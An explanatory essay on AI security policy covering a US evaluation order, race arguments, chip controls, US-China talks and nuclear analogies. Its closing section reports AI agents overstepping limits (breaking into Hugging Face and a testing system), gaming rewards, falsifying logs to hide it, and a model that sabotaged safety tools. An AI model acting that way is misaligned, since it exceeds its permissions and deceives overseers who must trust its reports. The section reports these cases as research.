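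Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying a hacking test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that academics, journalists and smaller companies cannot find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Even some of a model's own developers may not learn the threshold if they lack security clearance.

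The same official also sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they have cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would take some time, but it would give somebody outside the NSA a chance to catch mistakes. The NSA also has interests of its own. Fudan University's analysis cites reports that the agency kept using the earlier Mythos Preview, whose ability to find flaws is valuable in cyber operations.

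De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which its rules apply, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Officials could announce what level of automated hacking triggers a review without revealing the test. This would address much of the objection to secrecy. Hacking would still be the only trigger, but the public could at least see that choice and argue about it.

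### Is a narrow mandate a good start?

Supporters of a narrow mandate can point out that officials know how to carry it out. Evaluators can measure hacking on simulated networks, but there is no accepted test for whether a model will stay under control. Semafor's columnist argues that no laboratory or agency can certify a model as safe from the worst fears about AI, but that the government can get a head start on its hacking abilities. Nguyen warns that too broad a definition would exhaust the few people who can do the evaluations.

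A narrow rule is also easier to adopt. The May draft was nearly identical to the final order, but it was adopted only after the White House shortened the review. A version that covered loss of control would have strengthened the case of those who dismissed it as a project for doomers. Once an agency has staff, secure computers and working relations with developers, it can add tests for other dangers. Nguyen sees the order's procedures as early practice in skills that the security community will need for decades.

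The argument about adoption is convincing for June 2026, but the claim that officials can extend the mandate later has less support. The American definitions have narrowed. Biden's order named three dangers and NSM-25 added the automation of AI development, while Trump's order names only one. Most of that narrowing is due to a change of president, which is a reason not to count on steady expansion. The NSA's director cannot easily widen the definition alone, because the order ties it to cyber capabilities. The framework is also secret, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tried to widen the definition.

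Agencies sometimes work on risks they were not assigned, so it is also too simple to say that governments neglect whatever they do not measure. AISI studied self-replication after ministers had told it to concentrate on criminals and weapons, and the NSA joined in the guidance on control incidents although the June order has it assess models only for cyber capabilities. But an underfunded agency is more likely to do only what its mandate names. AISI had money and staff to spare for other work, while the American centre had about $15 million this year and, according to Transformer, no legal power to make anyone listen to its findings.

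Poor measurement can also hide a danger that officials do care about. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way.

A government can widen its definition before a perfect test exists. Biden's order used size as a stand-in, and the EU and California still do. The United States could keep the classified cyber benchmark and add a second trigger for models that can automate AI research. It could rely on developers' own assessments until better tests exist. NSM-25 already contained suitable wording.

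## What follows from treating a rival state as the main danger?

Fear of helping China led to a shorter White House review of new models. The same fear can be used to justify much bigger decisions, such as building transformative AI as fast as possible. This reasoning assumes that the most important outcome to avoid is a hostile state building it first.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known version of the argument. It says that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A company could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in algorithms within a year. This would produce superintelligence, perhaps before 2030.

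Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had far more advanced weapons than Iraq and won the ground war in about a hundred hours. He thought the leader in superintelligence might even overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by finding a rival's submarines. If the Chinese government had such a lead, it could dictate terms to every other country, perhaps permanently.

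On this view, the United States should stay ahead, guard its models and research secrets from spies, and keep advanced chips out of China. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

He also argued that a large lead would help with safety. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence, but he thought researchers could solve the problem. A country that was a year or two ahead could spend an extra six months on it at the most dangerous stage, while a country two months ahead could not. The leading country could also offer rivals a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence. He thought a treaty between equals would be unstable because either side could break it and win before the other caught up.

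In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also recommended that the Defense Department give AI projects top priority for supplies.

The argument is weaker if the advantage turns out smaller than expected, if the rival isn't really trying, or if the lead is too short to leave time for safety work. AISI estimated that two open Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The real lead may be longer, because American companies often have better models internally than the ones they sell. Still, the public evidence suggests a lead of months, and Aschenbrenner's plan requires a year or two.

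### Guarding the models and denying the chips

Governments can act on this argument without a Manhattan Project, for example by protecting models from theft, which makes sense on almost any view of the danger. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

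Chip controls are more contested. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several of them compare advanced chips to uranium and plutonium, as physical ingredients that governments can track and withhold.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the department extended the rules to those chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best.

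The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the controls mostly covered sales of chips to China and to companies based there, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

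On November 16 the Commerce Department released a rule to close the gap. Under its main test, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". One H200 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a company uses to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

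Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken a harder line.

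It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. If he is right, Chinese companies are using top-end chips despite the controls. But Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Trump has made the usual objection to a complete ban, that China will make whatever chips America refuses to sell it.

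American policy fits the race argument only partly. If a lead in AI would bring permanent dominance, selling a rival any useful chip would be reckless. The administration has licensed the H200 for sale to China, so it either doubts that premise or is weighing it against the benefits of selling chips and keeping China dependent on American technology.

### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows what the race argument depends on. A rival is racing to build transformative AI, and a country must decide whether to race too or hold back. Winning is worth 1 to the country, and losing is worth 0. If the country races, it has an even chance of winning, and the risk of a catastrophe that both sides share is 10%. If it holds back, the rival wins, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. The loss from a catastrophe is L.

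value of racing = 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.1L = 0.45 − 0.1L

value of holding back = 0.95 × 0 − 0.05L = −0.05L

Racing is the better choice only if 0.45 − 0.1L is greater than −0.05L, which means L must be below 9. The drop in value from a rival's win to a catastrophe must therefore be less than nine times the drop from winning to a rival's win.

Suppose the country could tolerate a rival's win and values it at 0.5. Racing is then worth 0.675 − 0.1L and holding back is worth 0.475 − 0.05L, so the limit falls to 4. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

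| Assumption | When racing pays |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | L below 9 |
| A rival's win is worth 0.5 | L below 4 |
| A rival's win is worth 1, as much as one's own | Never |
| The risk of catastrophe is the same either way | Always |
| The risk is 12% if the rival races alone | Always |

People usually settle these inputs when they describe the danger, before they calculate anything. An official who describes the rival as a would-be world dictator has already set the value of its victory at 0 or lower. For someone whose referent object is humanity, it matters less which government wins, so the value of a rival's victory moves towards 1. An analyst who counts only harm from enemies will leave out accidents that racing makes more likely. Leaving them out is the fourth assumption in the table, under which racing is worthwhile however terrible a catastrophe would be.

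Aschenbrenner also considered accidents. He thought a careful country with a good lead would be safer than a reckless one, which is closer to the view in the last row. His deepest disagreement with his critics is therefore about whether racing raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. If racing lowers the risk, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should want the careful country to race.

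Theoretical work partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead would be safer. Hatz summarizes a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. But a country that tries for a large lead and gets only a few months ahead ends up in the most dangerous kind of race. In the same model, spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

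### Is the rival really racing?

The example takes the rival's decision as given. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this is a mistake, and that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one state disarm another, the other state has a strong reason to attack before the system is finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be very hard for its makers to control. Whoever did control it could overpower courts, legislatures and voters at home, so winning the race might end democracy in the winning state.

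They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. To see this in the example, suppose also that mutual restraint is worth 0.8 to each side and carries no risk of catastrophe, and that a country racing alone is sure to win unless the 5% risk comes true. With L at 6, the country's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
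|---|---|---|
| Country races | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| Country holds back | −0.30 | 0.80 |

The country does best by doing whatever its rival does. It should race if it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to hold back, and hold back if it thinks the chance is higher. The rival's payoffs are the same, so each side may race only because it expects the other to. Both then get −0.15, when they could each have had 0.80 by holding back.

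These numbers produce a trust dilemma only if L, the harm from catastrophe, is between 3 and 9. Whatever its rival does, a country does better by racing if L is below 3 and by holding back if L is above 9. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore holds only if catastrophe is bad enough that a country should hold back when its rival does too, but not so bad that it should hold back even if its rival races.

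A state that wrongly believes its rival is racing could start a race. In 2022 Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that American leaders had several times raced against opponents who were far behind or had dropped out. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was in an all-out race to superintelligence, and argued that American talk of such a race could help to create it.

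Futerman made a related objection to *Situational Awareness* in his post *Against Aschenbrenner*. He thought the essay presented a national race as inevitable when essays like it help to cause one. He also criticized Aschenbrenner for barely considering a pause in development. He based part of his case on Nathan Sears's studies of how great powers handled earlier dangers.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that even if he underrated the alternatives, they might not work, and that a plan to protect humanity needs to explain why Beijing and Washington would keep to it. They can also argue that describing a danger can prompt sensible preparation, and that China could begin a full-scale effort later, when it would be too late for the United States to build a lead from nothing.

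The critics could reply that states can monitor large data centres and chip supplies, so a country need not rely on trust alone. In the example, the country's best choice would change if inspections raised its confidence in the rival's restraint from 40% to 60%. Nobody knows how well inspections would work, because no state has yet had to prove to another that it isn't training a dangerous model.

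The Chinese government's intentions are hard to read. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably buy every good chip it could, so the small orders look more like part of a long-term drive for self-sufficiency. But if DePue is right about the Blackwell chips, some Chinese companies may have passed up H200s because they had something better.

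### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, treats rival states as the main danger but rejects a race to dominance. Its co-authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety; Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI; and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival in two ways. If the bid succeeds, that state can dominate the others, and if its builders lose control of the system, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state refrains from an all-out bid because it expects the others to sabotage it.

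Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference, such as a hacker corrupting a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants and, as a last resort, to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because a huge secret compound would be easy to spot and would invite sabotage. They also wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to make America more competitive, partly by building more chips at home.

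In the worked example, deterrence lowers the chance that racing leads to victory. If sabotage cut that chance from 50% to 20%, racing would be worthwhile only if L were below 3.6. The idea is attractive because even a country that cares only about beating its rival would then have a reason for restraint. Mutual fear could slow both sides without requiring them to trust each other.

Many analysts, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, and a nuclear attack is obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the danger arrives, based on guesses about a rival's research. A bid for dominance is hard to distinguish from a large commercial data centre, and an important advance might be an idea that requires no new facilities.

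False alarms could therefore be common. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the others. They would raise 14 alarms on average, of which 9.5, or about two-thirds, would be false. A state that attacked on every alarm would mostly hit ordinary companies, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

Sabotage might also fail. Developers can store copies of a model's weights in many places, so destroying one data centre would delay a project but not end it. A state that expected an attack would also have reason to hide or bury its machines. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent, so a threat to do so is hard to believe.

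Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this, and suggested that governments spell out which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also regard MAIM partly as a description of how threatened states would behave anyway. That is a reasonable prediction about covert hacking, since states already hack each other. It is less persuasive as a claim about stability, which requires both sides to know where the limits are. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said what level of AI progress it would try to stop by force. Inspections would help, but two governments that could agree on them might have less need to threaten sabotage.

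### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping also agreed that their rival governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before 2026, the two governments' last official dialogue on AI was in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

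China and the United States settled the form of their AI talks when Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls AI "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term.

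Neither text mentions inspections or restricts what either country may build. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the American aims in more detail on November 10. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but also expected the competition to continue. Sharing test methods may be awkward. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear safety cooperation,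 which found that sharing more complex safety technologies requires each side to expose more sensitive information and takes more trust.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, without explaining what these would be or when negotiators would draft them, KJZZ reports. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first said this covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later described it as a rule against launching a major operation without a human. The second version is much weaker, since a commander could approve an operation and let machines choose every target in it.

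The official Chinese account doesn't confirm either claim. In the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump suggests more cooperation on superintelligence. The account doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions, and the only new joint commitment in it is an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi may have agreed to both in private, but so far the evidence for these stronger promises is what American officials have told reporters.

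The talks are still some evidence against the view that rivalry rules out cooperation. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though Washington had released its new chip rule three days earlier, but analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the détente. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that America's lead is small enough for China to believe it can catch up, which gives China a reason to avoid binding limits.

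An incident channel has a better chance than a treaty because neither side would have to slow down. It would also reduce the risk that one government mistakes an accident for an attack by the other, a danger the race argument tends to leave out. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Beijing might assume, without such a channel, that Washington had ordered it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

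Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorized access by an autonomous agent would likely trigger a notification. Each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to it, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

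## Are nuclear weapons and other past dangers good guides?

The proposals for an AI Manhattan Project and for deterrence by sabotage borrow from nuclear history, as do many proposals for restraint. The 43 works that Hatz reviewed cover the physicists who first worried about the bomb, Cold War strategy, treaties and international agencies, and safety rules for nuclear power. Five borrowed ideas matter most for AI policy.

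| Idea | Nuclear version | Proposed AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a scarce input | States restrict and count enriched uranium and plutonium | States restrict and count advanced chips |
| Inspection | Inspectors check that nobody diverts material from power plants to bombs | Inspectors check what large data centres are doing |
| Non-proliferation | Most states forgo nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology | States that accept safety rules get chips and a share of AI's benefits |
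| Deterrence | Each side can retaliate after an attack | Each side can sabotage the other's bid for superintelligence |
| An international agency | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards and inspects | A similar body for the most capable models |

Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is reasonable, but if similarities and differences both count in favour of the analogy, nothing could count against it. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI or didn't engage enough with a nuclear case, so the sample leans towards people who found the comparison helpful. A stricter test is to ask which policies would still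 work despite each difference.

### Six differences

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, which gives governments some of the leverage they have over uranium. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and people can use them from another country over the internet, which nobody can do with plutonium. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, whereas a plutonium bomb still takes kilograms of the metal, as it did in 1945. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in three years. Chip controls can therefore delay access to a given level of ability, but a fixed computation threshold will gradually stop working.

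Nuclear tests are hard to hide. In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days of the explosion. Training a model leaves no such trace. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz reviews, thinks that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the nuclear checks that succeeded, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Nuclear inspectors have missed things too, as when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while the IAEA was visiting Iraq's declared sites. Inspection is still a useful model for AI if inspectors can also visit undeclared sites.

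Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most frontier models. A treaty on AI would work only if each government could control its own companies. Nuclear power is a better guide here than nuclear weapons, because private firms run most American reactors under a federal regulator. Some works in Hatz's review recommend that AI developers demonstrate that certain risks are below a set limit before they proceed, as nuclear operators must. Others examine compulsory insurance, or recommend that companies decide in advance which incidents they will report. A country could adopt any of these rules without waiting for its rivals.

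A bomb is also much harder to copy than a model. Soviet spies stole American designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. Non-proliferation can work before a model leaks or its developer publishes it, but does little afterwards. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord argued from the Soviet spying that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Developers therefore shouldn't put off safety work until they are about to build a powerful system. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a long lead on safety may fail because the lead would be short.

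Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that AI is already a major economic technology, whereas nobody in the 1940s knew what nuclear energy would be worth. A general ban on AI would therefore cost much more. The bargain behind the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide, since a state may accept limits on dangerous uses in exchange for help with useful ones. Extra warheads add little once a country is sure it could strike back after a nuclear attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which extra AI stops adding to a state's power. Rivals may therefore find it harder to agree on a limit for AI.

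A warhead in storage does nothing until somebody uses it. Guards and locks keep people away from it, but the barriers around an AI agent may also have to withstand the agent's own attempts to get past them. Threats may deter a government from building a dangerous system, but there is little reason to expect them to deter the system itself. Reactor safety is a closer comparison, because reactor engineers plan for disasters that involve no enemy. Zaidi and Dafoe still expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear ones, because AI systems, unlike bombs and reactors, can adapt to their surroundings.

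An "IAEA for AI" would face most of these problems, and the IAEA itself has weaknesses. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone, and any permanent member of the Council can veto a penalty. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Hatz finds that many scholars would rather combine features of several institutions than copy one. They also note that governments today don't share the alarm that followed Hiroshima.

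### The plan to control atomic energy

That alarm was not enough to secure international control in 1946, although American officials had started planning for it before the bomb existed. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought that only international agreements could provide security after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

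In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, completed a detailed plan for the international control of atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and the public administrator David Lilienthal did much of the work. They saw "no prospect for security" in a treaty that relied only on inspection (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*). The same materials and plants could serve reactors or bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what a government intended. They proposed instead that an international authority control the raw materials and do all the dangerous work itself. A country that built its own enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

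The plan depended on cooperation between Washington and Moscow. Its drafters left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, disagreed. He added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

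Baruch presented his version on June 14, 1946, under which the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes what followed. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In November Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

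The Baruch Plan probably never had much chance. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946, around when Baruch made his speech, the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes.

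Hatz cites research by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude from the Soviet reaction that an AI plan that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. Beijing could raise the same objection to Trump's wish to leave superintelligence where it is, if a freeze kept American companies ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

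### Sears's explanation

The political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, blamed great-power rivalry for failures of macrosecuritization, an idea he developed in his doctoral dissertation. He reasoned that because no world government can act on humanity's behalf, the response to a global danger depends on whether the great powers agree about it. Their leaders can describe the danger as a threat to humanity or as a threat to the nation. If they fear one another more than the common danger, he argued, they settle on the national description and the response falls short.

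Sears thought three conditions influence which description prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups supporting each description are, and what leaders believe about the threat. In 1946 all three favoured the national description. The American nuclear monopoly was temporary, the scientists who wanted international control had less power than their opponents, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced that the bomb required giving up national control.

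Four of the ten cases he studied were at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the planet after a nuclear war. The others were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

### How the United States gave up biological weapons

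In 1969 the United States had stocks of biological weapons and a large programme to develop more. On November 25 President Nixon announced that the country would give them up and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for a treaty or ask the Soviet Union for anything in return.

In his announcement, Nixon presented biological weapons as a threat to humanity, warning that they could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. But his officials' earlier review was mostly about American interests. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable on the battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They were also cheap enough for poorer countries that could not afford other weapons of mass destruction. The United States would lose little by giving up its own biological weapons, and it would gain if other countries did the same.

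Britain suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and Nixon later supported the idea. Reasoning about the national interest helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, a rule that protected everyone. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violation only in 1992. The treaty still made biological weapons illegitimate, and most countries have since joined it. The Soviet violation is a warning about AI agreements without inspections, such as those Washington and Beijing announced in 2026.

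National interest also helped protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting the chemicals that destroy ozone would benefit the United States even if no other country joined. In 1987, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to cut these chemicals.

### Does rivalry explain the failures?

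Sears's definition of failure makes his theory difficult to test. He counted a macrosecuritization as a failure if somebody with a reasonable claim to be heard presented a danger as a threat to humanity, but states did not do enough to reduce it. Failure therefore leaves the danger in place by definition. Evidence could contradict the claim that national framing causes the weak response, but to test it, a researcher would have to record how leaders described each danger before learning the outcome.

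The ten cases also provide less evidence than it might seem. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they aren't independent, and the outcome for AI is still open. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic negotiations as close to a single observation, because one large shock might have changed the result. They recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions, and giving less weight to how the episode ended.

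The dates don't fit a simple version of the theory. All four partial successes began during the Cold War, when rivalry between great powers was intense. In the 1990s, when the United States had no equal, states made little progress on global warming or biodiversity loss. Sears could answer that success depends on a stable balance of power. By 1969 each superpower could destroy the other and neither expected that to change soon, while in 1946 the balance was about to shift. This theory is better, but it gives little reason for optimism about AI, because China still hopes to catch up.

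Rivalry might also cause both the national framing and the failure. If so, persuading leaders to talk about humanity would achieve little, because they would still fear each other. One way to test this is to compare how the same rivals handled different dangers. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a complete ban on biological weapons. The following month they signed agreements that only limited nuclear missiles and missile defences. The rivals and their leaders were the same, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that both governments considered nuclear weapons essential, while the American government, at least, thought it could do without biological ones.

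Other scholars put less weight on rivalry. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, think the division of the world into states inclines policymakers to "eternalize" global dangers. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but emphasizes timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb.

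*my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, an online summary of the article, gives a second reason. People believe that nuclear deterrence prevents major wars, and the chance that it will fail in any one year may be low. Each generation therefore keeps the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, for example, the chance of one within a century would be about 63%. AI could follow the same pattern if each new model brought large profits and only a small additional risk. The summary also gives reasons to doubt the common hope that AI will be different because the danger would end once researchers learned to make superintelligence safe. The work may be slow and messy, and a solution may not last.

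If timing matters this much, governments should agree on limits before their armed forces and economies depend on the most capable systems. They may be able to do so while still thinking about national security. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, goes further and argues that efforts to protect humanity from nuclear war will succeed only if states see them as serving their own security. Nixon's decision is consistent with that, but it was unusually easy because he hardly needed what he gave up.

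The easiest AI agreements to reach are therefore likely to cover uses that add much danger but little power. One example is letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, which almost all the security practitioners in IST's survey opposed. Superintelligence is a much harder case because governments expect it to be extremely useful. Before agreeing not to build it, they would have to conclude that their own countries would be safer without it, as Nixon's officials did about biological weapons.

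## Do security framings cover AI systems that act against instructions?

Analysts of misuse look for a person with bad intentions. In loss of control, the hazard is the system's own behaviour, and everyone involved may mean well. When they do, the misuse formula gives an expected harm of zero.

Analysts often study either the misuse of AI or the harm AI systems cause by their own actions, and leave the other out. The 2018 report on malicious use excluded accidents, while Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 covers only harm that comes mainly from the model's own actions. In March 2025 two advocacy groups sent the White House advice on its AI Action Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote that the most plausible catastrophic risks of the next four years were in biology and cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked for a whistleblower programme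 to report signs of "AI control loss", and justified it partly by the need to avoid strengthening America's adversaries. Loss of control can therefore be presented as a security problem, but in this case the argument still relied partly on a foreign threat.

### Why a model might overstep

A model can learn to disobey without anyone programming it to. Developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts automatically, and making the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. If a model can score well by looking up the answer instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking, training makes it more likely to look up answers.

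OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example from a boat-racing game, in which a program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. In a recent example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward.

Such habits may spread to other behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real programming tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

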